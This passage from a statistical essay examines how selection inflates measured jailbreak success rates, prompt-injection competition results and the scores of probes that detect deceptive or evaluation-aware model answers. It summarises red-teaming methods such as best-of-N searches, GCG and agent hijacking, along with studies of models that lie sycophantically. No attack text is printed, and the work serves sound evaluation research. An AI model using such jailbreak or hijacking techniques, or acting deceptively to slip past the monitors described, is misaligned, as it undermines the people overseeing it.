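Union coverage has no winner's curse if the researcher fixed the list of combinations in advance, because nobody picks a winner. But like any count of "at least one success", it gives an overly lenient judge more chances to make a mistake.

### Attackers choose too

Reporting the maximum can be defended because real attackers also look for the best jailbreak and use it. A security test should measure what a determined opponent can do, and the average over a grid of settings doesn't describe any particular opponent. Maple and colleagues accept this and propose publishing the other figures alongside the best rate.

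The argument justifies an interest in the strongest attack, but the highest measured score still tends to overstate that attack's success rate because of the winner's curse. An attacker who picks a prompt by testing on a small batch of requests can be misled by luck in the same way as the researcher.

The winning prompt's 37% score is a poor estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. An attacker who uses that prompt once on each new request will succeed 30% of the time, and a tester worried about this attacker should score the prompt on new requests. An attacker who can try all ten prompts on each request and see whether any worked will succeed far more often. If the prompts succeed independently, the rate is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A tester worried about this kind of attacker should report the ten-try rate.

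The size of the inflation depends on how many candidate jailbreaks testers try and how many requests they score them on. A model can therefore look weaker than its rival just because testers tried more prompts on it or used a smaller batch of requests. Overestimating may be the safer error, particularly as testers never find every attack, but the size of the overestimate is unrelated to the strength of the attacks they missed.

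Some tests don't need a success rate. If a person confirms that an answer contains dangerous instructions, the model can produce them, and selection cannot inflate that finding, however many attempts failed first. *Comparison requires valid measurement* exempts such "existence proofs" from its criticism. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies a similar standard to human testers who look for one strategy that works on eight fixed questions. Any attack that gets detailed enough answers to more than five of them counts as a high-risk vulnerability. That is a sensible trigger for repairs, but getting six out of eight does not establish a 75% success rate on other questions, because the testers developed the attack against those same eight.

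*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. Participants broke every model at least once, so the existence of a successful attack did not distinguish the models, but success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Even these rates depend on whether one counts attempts or submissions. Participants made 271,588 attempts, looked at the results and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions gives a higher rate, 12.8%, partly because participants could hold back attempts that had visibly failed.

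They also built a benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Each attack was included because it had worked at least once on a particular model. If a developer reruns it on that model, the success rate will probably be below 100%, for the same reason that the saved variants in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* often failed on later tries. A comparison between one of the 13 models and a newer one also favors the newer one, since some of the attacks were chosen because they worked on the older model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in tests after the competition, attacks often carried over from the more robust models to the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

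### Separate requests for development and scoring

Sample splitting avoids most of this problem. *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviors for testing models, sets aside 100 for development and 410 for scoring, and forbids tuning on the 410 or on anything with the same meaning. Its developers had found that several earlier papers scored attacks on the same measure the attacks had optimised. But Maple and colleagues took their 100 requests from HarmBench and used all of them for both development and scoring.

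*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, is the best source for a measured drop between the two sets. The researchers tuned a single prompt on 25 requests, then tried it on 100 others. Its success rate went from 88% to 84% on Llama 2 and from 100% to 98% on Vicuna. They did the same with three older methods. Across all eight pairs of scores, the average drop was only 0.4 points, and three of the scores went up.

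This is evidence that a tuned jailbreak can hold up on new requests, but the estimate is imprecise. With 25 requests, each one counts for four percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between 88% and 84% is about 7.5 points. The Llama 2 result could easily have come from a true drop of ten points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of tuning the prompt from any effect of choosing among finished prompts.

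In its 2025 agent-hijacking tests, CAISI measured whether hidden instructions could make an AI agent carry out a malicious task. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the agent's ordinary tasks and scored them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments.

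CAISI gives no success rate for the development tasks, so the drop from those to the held-out tasks is unknown. If the team scored several new attacks on the held-out tasks and reported the best as the "strongest", those tasks also served as a selection set, and the reported rate could be inflated by a winner's curse. But this could hardly explain a rise of 70 points, since even the best of 1,000 equally good attacks on 25 items would gain only about 30 points by luck.

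Developers of automated attackers now reserve more than just requests for testing. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained a model to attack other models, then tested it on tasks and scenarios it had not seen in training. It also replayed some of the model's attacks against versions of GPT that the model had not trained against. Such tests show whether an attacker works under new conditions, but they are less useful for measuring selection inflation because the conditions change along with the data.

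*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) chose the checkpoint of its attacking model with the highest success rate on validation data. That checkpoint succeeded 85% of the time on familiar kinds of goal and 29% on new kinds. It is hard to tell how much of this drop is due to selection, because an untrained model that had gone through no such selection also fell, from 34% to 21%. The new goals were evidently harder, or their success detectors stricter, and training on the familiar goals probably widened the gap for the chosen checkpoint. Measuring the effect of selection would require comparing that checkpoint's validation score with its score on fresh requests of the same kind, using the same judge.

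## Letting one judge both pick and score the winner

Testing a jailbreak on new requests removes the part of its score that came from luck with the old ones. But if the same judge scores the new answers, it can repeat the errors that helped the jailbreak win. A search keeps whatever the judge marks as a success, including harmless answers that it marks wrongly, and it collects more of these errors as it goes through more answers.

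Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. In a test with one answer per request, that adds at most one point to the ASR. Now suppose a search collects 392 answers to each request, as Huang and colleagues did, and all of them are harmless. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one answer to a given request is 1 − 0.99^392, so the model would get an ASR of 98%.

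Even when a few answers are real successes, the search can still usually select a false one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge flags every harmful answer but also 1% of the harmless ones. A search that stops at the first flagged answer will stop at a harmless one about ten times out of 11.

### Random and systematic errors

Running the same judge again can expose a random mistake, but not one the judge makes every time. Suppose two judges each flag 1% of harmless answers as harmful. The first errs at random, so any harmless answer has a 1% chance of being flagged on each reading. The second always flags the same 1%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found an error of this second kind in OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

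Rerunning the first judge on each selected answer removes 99% of its false alarms, but rerunning the second judge removes none. Testing the attack on new requests doesn't help either if it keeps producing the kind of answer that the second judge misclassifies. The researcher needs a different judge or human labels to expose that error.

Real judges make both random errors and errors particular to the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when language models compared pairs of answers, 14% of their verdicts changed on a second run. It recommends repeated trials for the random noise and panels of judges for results that depend on which judge is used.

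Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four jailbreak attacks on five models, with two versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For the attack PAIR, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge.

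At least part of the drop comes from the stricter standard of ten verdicts in a row, rather than from inflation. An answer that the judge flags 90% of the time will be flagged ten times in a row only 35% of the time. According to the paper, even the single verdict came after the search had ended, so a lucky verdict during the search could not have inflated it. Comparing the verdict that ended the search with the average of later verdicts on the same answer would isolate the inflation. The sample is also a problem, because at least some settings used only ten requests, so one changed result moves the ASR by ten points. However, an appendix gives the number of requests as 1,000.

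In another of their experiments, the search accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row. The share of prompts that later passed ten more verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. A search that stops at the first harmful verdict apparently accepts many borderline cases.

Making the judge deterministic eliminates this instability, as Monteuuis and colleagues say, but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge with some randomness flags a certain harmless answer 60% of the time. Without the randomness, it may flag that answer every time. The error is then systematic, so repeating the judgment no longer reveals it.

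### Judges that share mistakes

Huang and colleagues used separate models to pick and to judge, but they trained both in the same way, on different data from the same source. *Comparison requires valid measurement* repeated the experiment and found that picking answers with the separate scorer instead of the judge lowered the ASR only modestly. This may be because most of the selected answers really were harmful or because the two models made the same mistakes, and agreement between the models can't distinguish these explanations.

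Computer programs make a cleaner test, because running them shows whether they work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them without running them. With one program per problem, the share the judge approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points. It approved about 88% of its picks, but only 29% of the picks worked, barely more than the 27% of randomly chosen programs that did.

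A larger Qwen judge, choosing from the same programs, still had a gap of 38 points. In a related test, Zhou gave incorrect programs to three judges from two model families. All three accepted the same 16% of them, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Making the judges write their own solutions first cut the larger judge's gap to 23 points, but it made the small judge slightly worse because most of its solutions were wrong. The method is also hard to apply to jailbreaks, which have no single correct answer to compare with.

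Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, also found that jailbreak judges share mistakes. They compared four judges with human labels. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have stayed near 54%. A panel of judges therefore offers less protection than its size suggests. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

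### How often judges are wrong

The simplest judge counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested this method on 1,361 answers that people had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1. It overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average. One reason is that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make models less capable, so the answers were often vague or incoherent. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly useless to an attacker. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and it was off by only 0.01 on average.

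Average error doesn't show how often a judge raises false alarms, because these can cancel out the harmful answers it misses. To separate the two errors, we can measure *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and *recall*, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 answers, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the task, and the other three were general chat models given a short instruction. The last column below shows the ASR each judge would have reported, calculated from the share of answers labelled harmful and the other two columns.

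| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the low recall may not apply to stronger models or better prompts. Even with the advantage of being tested on its own developers' validation data, the classifier flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless answers, or 16%. If errors were independent, a search would have an even chance of at least one false alarm after four harmless answers.

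In long searches, a judge's false-alarm rate matters more than its overall accuracy. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a jailbreak benchmark, chose its judge partly because it rarely flagged harmless answers, accepting that this might understate success rates.

### Correcting the success rate

If a researcher knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra can remove the average effect of its errors. Let a be the true ASR, T the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its recall) and F the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then, on average,

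measured ASR = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (measured ASR − F) / (T − F)

For Gao's classifier, the measured ASR is 52.9%, T is 97.4% and F is 16.0%. The corrected ASR is 36.9 / 81.4, or 45.3%. This necessarily matches the human labels, because T and F come from the same answers.

Gao suggests multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision as a shortcut. That gives 44.2%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the harmful answers the classifier missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most harmful answers, the shortcut gives 8% instead of 45%. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so a figure from one test may be wrong for another even if the judge behaves identically in both.

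Researchers estimate T and F from a sample of answers with human labels, and these estimates have errors too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for those errors. For a judge with T at 90% and F at 30%, and a measured rate of 30%, they calculate that getting a 95% interval narrower than ten points takes about 200 labelled answers, even if the test is unlimited in size.

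The formula still works if the new test has a different share of harmful answers, provided T and F stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they can change. On biology questions, where the judge had to recognise correct answers, T − F was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the measured rate into an error of 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same T and F for two models reversed their order, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem.

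### Why known error rates can fail after a search

Wan and colleagues tested the HarmBench classifier on 1,040 answers from two Llama models under the GCG attack, 48 of which one of the researchers had labelled as successes. The classifier caught 27 of the 48, a recall of 56% compared with 97% in Gao's data. It flagged six of the other 992, a false positive rate of 0.6% compared with 16%. The measured ASR was 3.2%, and correcting it with Gao's error rates gives a true ASR of minus 16%, which is impossible. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from different ideas of harm, since many of the missed successes were fake news or fake reviews, and the labels reflect one person's criterion. Those differences still affect the result when a researcher uses published error rates to correct an ASR.

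A search also shifts the mix of answers toward the judge's mistakes. If the search keeps only answers that the judge flagged, a deterministic judge will flag all of them again, harmful or not. For these answers, T and F are both 100%, so the formula divides by zero. No correction based on that judge's verdicts can recover the true rate, because the verdicts are the same for harmful and harmless answers.

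Schwinn and colleagues studied answers of this kind. They attacked four models, kept the answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. That version had been off by only 0.02 on average in the 2024 tests. Yet by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, so the figure needs confirming, but 22% fits its report that the most harmless rating was the most common.

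They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. The judges did only slightly better than that. They might do better on ordinary answers, because the subset no longer included obvious refusals, which any judge gets right. But the harder sample is the relevant one for scoring the winners of a search.

The correction also changed which attack looked strongest. Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest measured ASR in one comparison but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. This may underestimate Best-of-N, because the search stops when the judge flags an answer, while a real attacker who received a useless answer would keep trying. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request, which makes it more likely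 that at least one is a real success.

A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to how well it picks winners. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When picking the best of four answers to the same prompt, the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose among answers to the same prompt.

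The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the flagged answers from the final test. If the judge reports an ASR of 50% and people confirm 60 of 100 sampled successes, the attack produced a confirmed harmful answer on about 30% of requests. Labelling a sample of the unflagged answers shows how many successes the judge missed. Both samples have to come from the attack and model being tested, because the researcher needs the judge's error rates on those answers.

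## Choosing a probe's layer and settings

In a probe study, researchers compare versions of a detector rather than prompts or answers, as they would in a jailbreak search. Suppose a researcher wants to recognise deceptive answers from a model with 32 layers. They train probes on one set of labelled answers and test them on another 200, half honest and half deceptive.

At every layer, the model computes a list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe might read only the last token's activations or their average over the whole answer. Researchers also choose the type of probe. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activations for honest answers from the average for deceptive ones and scores a new answer by how far its activations lie in that direction. Logistic regression learns a weight for each activation, with a penalty on large weights, and the strength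 of the penalty is another setting. A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer.

Studies often plot AUROC by layer and report the peak. If a study uses the 200 test answers to choose the layer, those answers are a selection set.

### How much the best layer's score is inflated

If a probe's true AUROC is 0.8, its measured AUROC on 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers has a standard error of about 0.031, by a standard formula. If probes at all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 0.865 on average, which is 0.065 too high.

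The real figure is usually much smaller because probes on neighbouring layers make nearly the same errors. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so most of the information available to a probe at layer 15 is still there at layer 16. The probes are also scored on the same test answers. If the errors for every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.02, and real differences between the layers would reduce it further.

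This similarity varies with the layers and the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones. For simple facts, the probes from late layers pointed in similar directions, but those from early layers did not. For arithmetic, the directions from late layers were less similar.

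Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the inflation directly. They trained probes to read properties of a word, such as its last letter, from 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 language models. They split the examples for each of their eleven tasks, about 800 per task, into three parts. For each part, they picked the layer that did best on the other two and recorded its accuracy on that part. The peak of the ordinary layer curve was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than this held-out accuracy, depending on the task. For 12 equally good layers with independent errors and a true accuracy of 70%, the formula would give 2.6 points.

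Those gaps are averages over 16 models, so the gap for a single model could be larger. They may also be slightly too low, because the probes used to choose a layer were trained partly on the data that was left out. The gap didn't grow with model depth, but the researchers probed 12 layers in every model, so this is little evidence about the effect of having more layers to choose from.

Some studies use a significance test to show that a peak score is not a product of the search. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether probes could detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and searched 33 to 65 layers per model. Its weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, was about seven standard errors above chance, which is more than enough to remain significant after correcting for 49 layers. So the probe detects something, but 0.686 may still be a little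 too high. The paper also found that probes often transferred poorly to new subject areas. It picked the best layer for each new area using that area's own scores, which can only make transfer look better, so selection cannot explain the poor results.

### Peaks that deserve more suspicion

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for signs that language models represent whether they are being tested. In one small Llama model, the best of 15 layers had an AUROC of 0.86, while the average layer had 0.56. The paper takes such a large gap to mean that the signal is confined to certain layers, which may be right, but chance variation between layers can also produce one.

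Checking the layers next to the peak can help show whether the peak is noise, because a real signal should not usually vanish and return from one layer to the next. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 for layers 11 to 15 of Gemma 3 4B, and uses the peaks to decide where to intervene in the model. A curve this jagged suggests that the probes' errors are only weakly correlated across layers, so choosing the best layer inflates its score more than it would if neighbouring layers shared most of their errors.

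A probe's best layer can be less reliable than its best score, because when several layers are nearly tied, a few test items can move the peak to a distant layer without changing the score much. This matters for *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which treats the depth of the best layer as a result and compares it across models of different sizes. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of models that mix up facts given in a prompt, chose each probe's layer on 200 examples and scored it on another 200. Repeating the procedure with a different random seed changed the chosen layer in 10 of the 16 models. Choosing the layer on separate examples still kept the selection from inflating the scores, but a single run would have been weak evidence about which layer was best.

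### Small test sets, rare positives and combined settings

Selection can matter much more when the test set is small. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed six models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They tested each model on three benchmarks, with its trained weights and with random ones. Choosing the layer by its test score, instead of on separate validation data, raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, choosing on test data made an earlier layer look better than the model's output layer, but the layer chosen on validation data was worse than the output layer.

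Selection inflation may account for only part of the 0.034. Jeon and colleagues subtracted the test score of the validation-chosen layer from the highest test score, so the difference also includes any real loss from choosing a worse layer. One of the benchmarks had 159 test recordings, all from the same four people, so its effective sample was even smaller. On that benchmark, two runs of one comparison ended up with different layers because the layers' validation scores were nearly tied, and the apparent benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

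A large test set can also give an imprecise estimate of AUROC if positive cases are rare, as deception may be in ordinary use. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.8, the estimate from 500 honest and 500 deceptive answers has a standard error of 0.014. With 990 honest and ten deceptive answers, the standard error is about 0.085, six times as large. AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones, so adding more honest answers can't make up for having only ten deceptive ones.

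Trying several settings at each layer multiplies the number of candidates. Combining 32 layers with three ways of reading tokens, three types of probe and six penalty strengths gives 1,728. If the candidates were equally good and independent, the multiplier κ would rise from about 2.1 for the layers alone to 3.4. Changing the probe's type or the tokens it reads may also change its errors more than moving up one layer does, which would make the candidates less alike.

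Choosing the threshold on the test set adds a further bias. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tested a probe for evaluation awareness on 120 items and reported its best layer, which had an AUROC of 0.81. It then chose the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates on the same 120 items, which gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 77%. On 60 positive and 60 negative items, a detector that scores items at random would average about 55% with a threshold chosen this way, instead of 50%. The bias should be smaller for a detector that works, because fewer thresholds are close to the best.

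The researchers also compared the probe with ten random directions at the layer where the probe scored best. The random directions had a mean AUROC of 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This comparison favours the probe because its score was the best from many layers, while the random directions were tested at only one. But even the best of 64 independent random directions would typically reach only about 0.72, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole result. The researchers also fixed the probe's directions before their main experiment, which used different prompts.

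### Testing whether SAE probes help

A fair comparison between kinds of probe has to account for the number of versions of each. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would help someone who already had the usual methods. To build each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes in the training data.

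The ordinary toolkit contained five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the procedure. This time they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUROC fell slightly.

This can happen because validation scores are noisy, so a new method sometimes scores highest by luck and is chosen over a better one. The result was similar when the researchers made conditions harder by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting.

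Kantamneni and colleagues warn that they could have reached the opposite conclusion by building probes from many SAEs and picking the best by test score. Their smallest test sets had 100 examples. On a balanced set of that size, the best of six equally good probes with a true AUROC of 0.8 would score about 0.06 too high if their errors were independent. If their errors were correlated, the overestimate would be smaller, but it could still exceed the real differences between methods.

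They first narrowed down the SAEs using average test scores across the datasets, so their selection was not fully independent of the test data. That should have favoured the SAE probes, so it can't explain why those probes failed to help.

When the researchers deliberately corrupted labels or tested on a different kind of text, validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data. They therefore compared ordinary logistic regression with a single SAE probe instead of using validation scores to pick a method. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

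### When validation data choose a poor layer

Keeping validation and test data apart prevents selection inflation, but it does not guarantee a good choice. Validation led to a poor choice of layer in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether existing lie detectors could recognise falsehoods that a model told while playing a character, such as a flat-earther. For each probe, the researchers held back some of its training data and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on those examples.

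For most probes, this rule chose a layer near the middle of the model. But for two probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it chose layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer Llama model. One, an instruction probe, was trained on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other, a single-question probe, was built from the answers "yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?"

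At layer 4, the instruction probe separated the model's false answers in character from its true answers as a normal assistant with an AUROC of 0.645. On four harder tests, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.55, close to chance. The single-question probe scored between 0.29 and 0.51 on all five tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore chose new layers for these two probes, 22 and 36, by their scores on a separate set of role-play scenarios. The instruction probe's AUROC rose to 0.862 on the first test but fell to 0.170 on a test where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. The single-question probe's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.956. An AUROC near zero means a probe puts almost every pair in the wrong order, so the later layers carried a strong signal, but it often tracked something other than truth.

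Poulis and colleagues show that an early layer can do well in validation and still be a bad choice. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 of 32 onwards the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, as if the word "not" were absent. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. Layer 4 and a middle layer would score almost the same on a validation set without negations, so a rule that prefers the earliest of the best layers could pick layer 4. Something similar may explain the choices in the lie-detector study.

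This failure differs from the winner's curse because layer 4 would still score high on a larger validation set of plain statements. The researcher needs validation examples that separate truth from whatever else the probe might be using.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, similarly had little information for choosing a layer. In cross-validation on the training data, their deception probe scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12, the earlier of the two. Scores this close to the maximum can be inflated by almost nothing, but they are also very little help in predicting which layer will work best elsewhere. On one outside dataset, where the system prompt determined whether an answer was deceptive, as in the training data, the best probe scored 0.992.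 On another, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, the best score was 0.706.

### What each selection rule allows researchers to claim

Bajwa and Poesio used only training data to choose the layer, so the choice cannot have inflated the 0.706. They can present it as an estimate of how well the whole procedure transfers to that dataset. It does not show how well logistic regression could do at its own best layer, because they chose the layer using difference-of-means probes. They acknowledge that this may have slightly disadvantaged the other probes.

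As Cawley and Talbot's experiment showed, a cross-validated score can be inflated if it is also used to choose the winner. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained a probe for every combination of layer and token rule and picked the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but the researcher needs other data to estimate how well that layer performs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoided this problem when choosing its penalty strength by using nested cross-validation, which keeps the examples used for scoring out of the choice.

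Another approach is to choose the layer whose probes transfer best between subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on datasets for one of five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, and tested them on another. They used the average AUROC to pick a layer, and then to choose the probe type, the token rule and the penalty. This favours settings that generalise across types, which a score on a single dataset can't measure. But the paper also reports transfer between the same five types as a result, so the search has inflated those scores to some extent. The inflation is probably small, because most of the datasets had about 1,200 statements, and an AUROC of 0.95 on that many has a standard error of about 0.007.

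Their main negative result does not have this problem, because it was measured on lies that played no part in the tuning. Probes trained on the five types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A bad choice of layer is unlikely to explain this, since probes trained on sycophantic lies at the same layer scored above 0.95 on new examples of them. The probes trained on other kinds of truth had evidently not learned to use the information available at that layer.

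According to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also used role-play scenarios to choose their layers. If so, the choice of layer inflates their score on those scenarios but not their scores on other kinds of deception, such as hiding insider trading. That choice may have been imprecise. Bajwa and Poesio used a version of the role-play dataset with only 54 examples, half of them deceptive. With that many examples, an AUROC estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 when the true value is 0.8.

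Researchers can also take a layer from earlier work. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B because Ying and colleagues had found the best transfer there. This adds no selection inflation as long as the earlier study did not use the new study's test data to choose the layer.

Averaging over layers avoids having to pick one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) averaged probes from six layers to detect deception and would have dropped a layer only if its probe had barely learned the training data. All six passed, and the test data did not influence the choice. A detector that averages over layers can still perform poorly, however. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested Latent Guard, a detector of harmful requests that averages over every layer. When it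 read the end of the user's request, it ranked reworded requests less accurately than a classifier based on word frequencies did, in all 15 models.

The selection rule can also change how robust a probe appears. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements written in textbook style and tested them on other styles, such as clinical notes. When the researchers picked the best layer for each style using its test scores, the AUROC was on average 0.095 lower for the other styles than for textbook style. The gap was 0.160 when they picked one layer using textbook data alone. Selection inflation may explain some of the difference, but some layers may also be truly better for certain styles. A hospital that has only textbook examples for choosing a layer should expect the larger gap, while one with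 its own labelled notes might do better by using them to choose.

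## Choosing interpretability features from thousands of candidates

A search through SAE features can involve tens of thousands of candidates, compared with a few dozen when choosing a probe's layer. Researchers usually choose a feature and score it on the same examples.

A researcher records how strongly each feature fires on two groups of texts, such as deceptive and honest answers, and keeps the few features that differ most. The researcher then shows, on the same texts, that these features separate the groups. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, follow the common ranking procedure before testing what it finds. They score every feature by Cohen's d and keep the top 100 out of 16,384 or 65,536:

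d = (mean activation in one group − mean activation in the other) / standard deviation within the groups

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Some researchers disclose that they used the same data twice. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) selects and plots features on the same small dataset, and calls them candidates rather than established detectors. It is reasonable to use such a plot to suggest which features to test, but selection produced some of the separation it shows.

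### What 32,000 useless features look like

Suppose an SAE has 32,000 features, none of which is related to deception. A researcher tests whether each one fires more strongly on deceptive texts, and counts a result as significant if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 tests. On average, about 32 features will pass. Correlation between features doesn't change this average, but it makes the number vary more from one dataset to the next.

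The top feature will pass by a wide margin. For 32,000 independent candidates, the multiplier κ is about 4.1, so the winner's score is typically about four standard errors above zero. A useless feature chosen in advance would score that high about once in 50,000 tests. With 50 texts in each group, the standard error of d is 0.2, so the winner has a d of about 0.8, which is a large effect and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. The true effect is zero, so the entire 0.8 is selection inflation. The normal curve is only a rough approximation here, because many SAE features fire on only a few texts.

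Using more texts reduces the problem. With 1,000 in each group, the best useless feature would have a d just under 0.2. Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each of their collections, and their top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. If every feature had been useless, that average would have been 0.15 or less, so luck explains little of their result. The features were responding to a real difference between the groups, though it turned out not to be the intended one.

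### Controlling false discoveries

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive among 32,000 features below 5% means testing each feature at a significance level of 0.05 / 32,000, which requires a score of about 4.7 standard errors. This can be stricter than necessary. For example, *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) divided by the total number of features in each SAE, although most of them never fired on its test videos.

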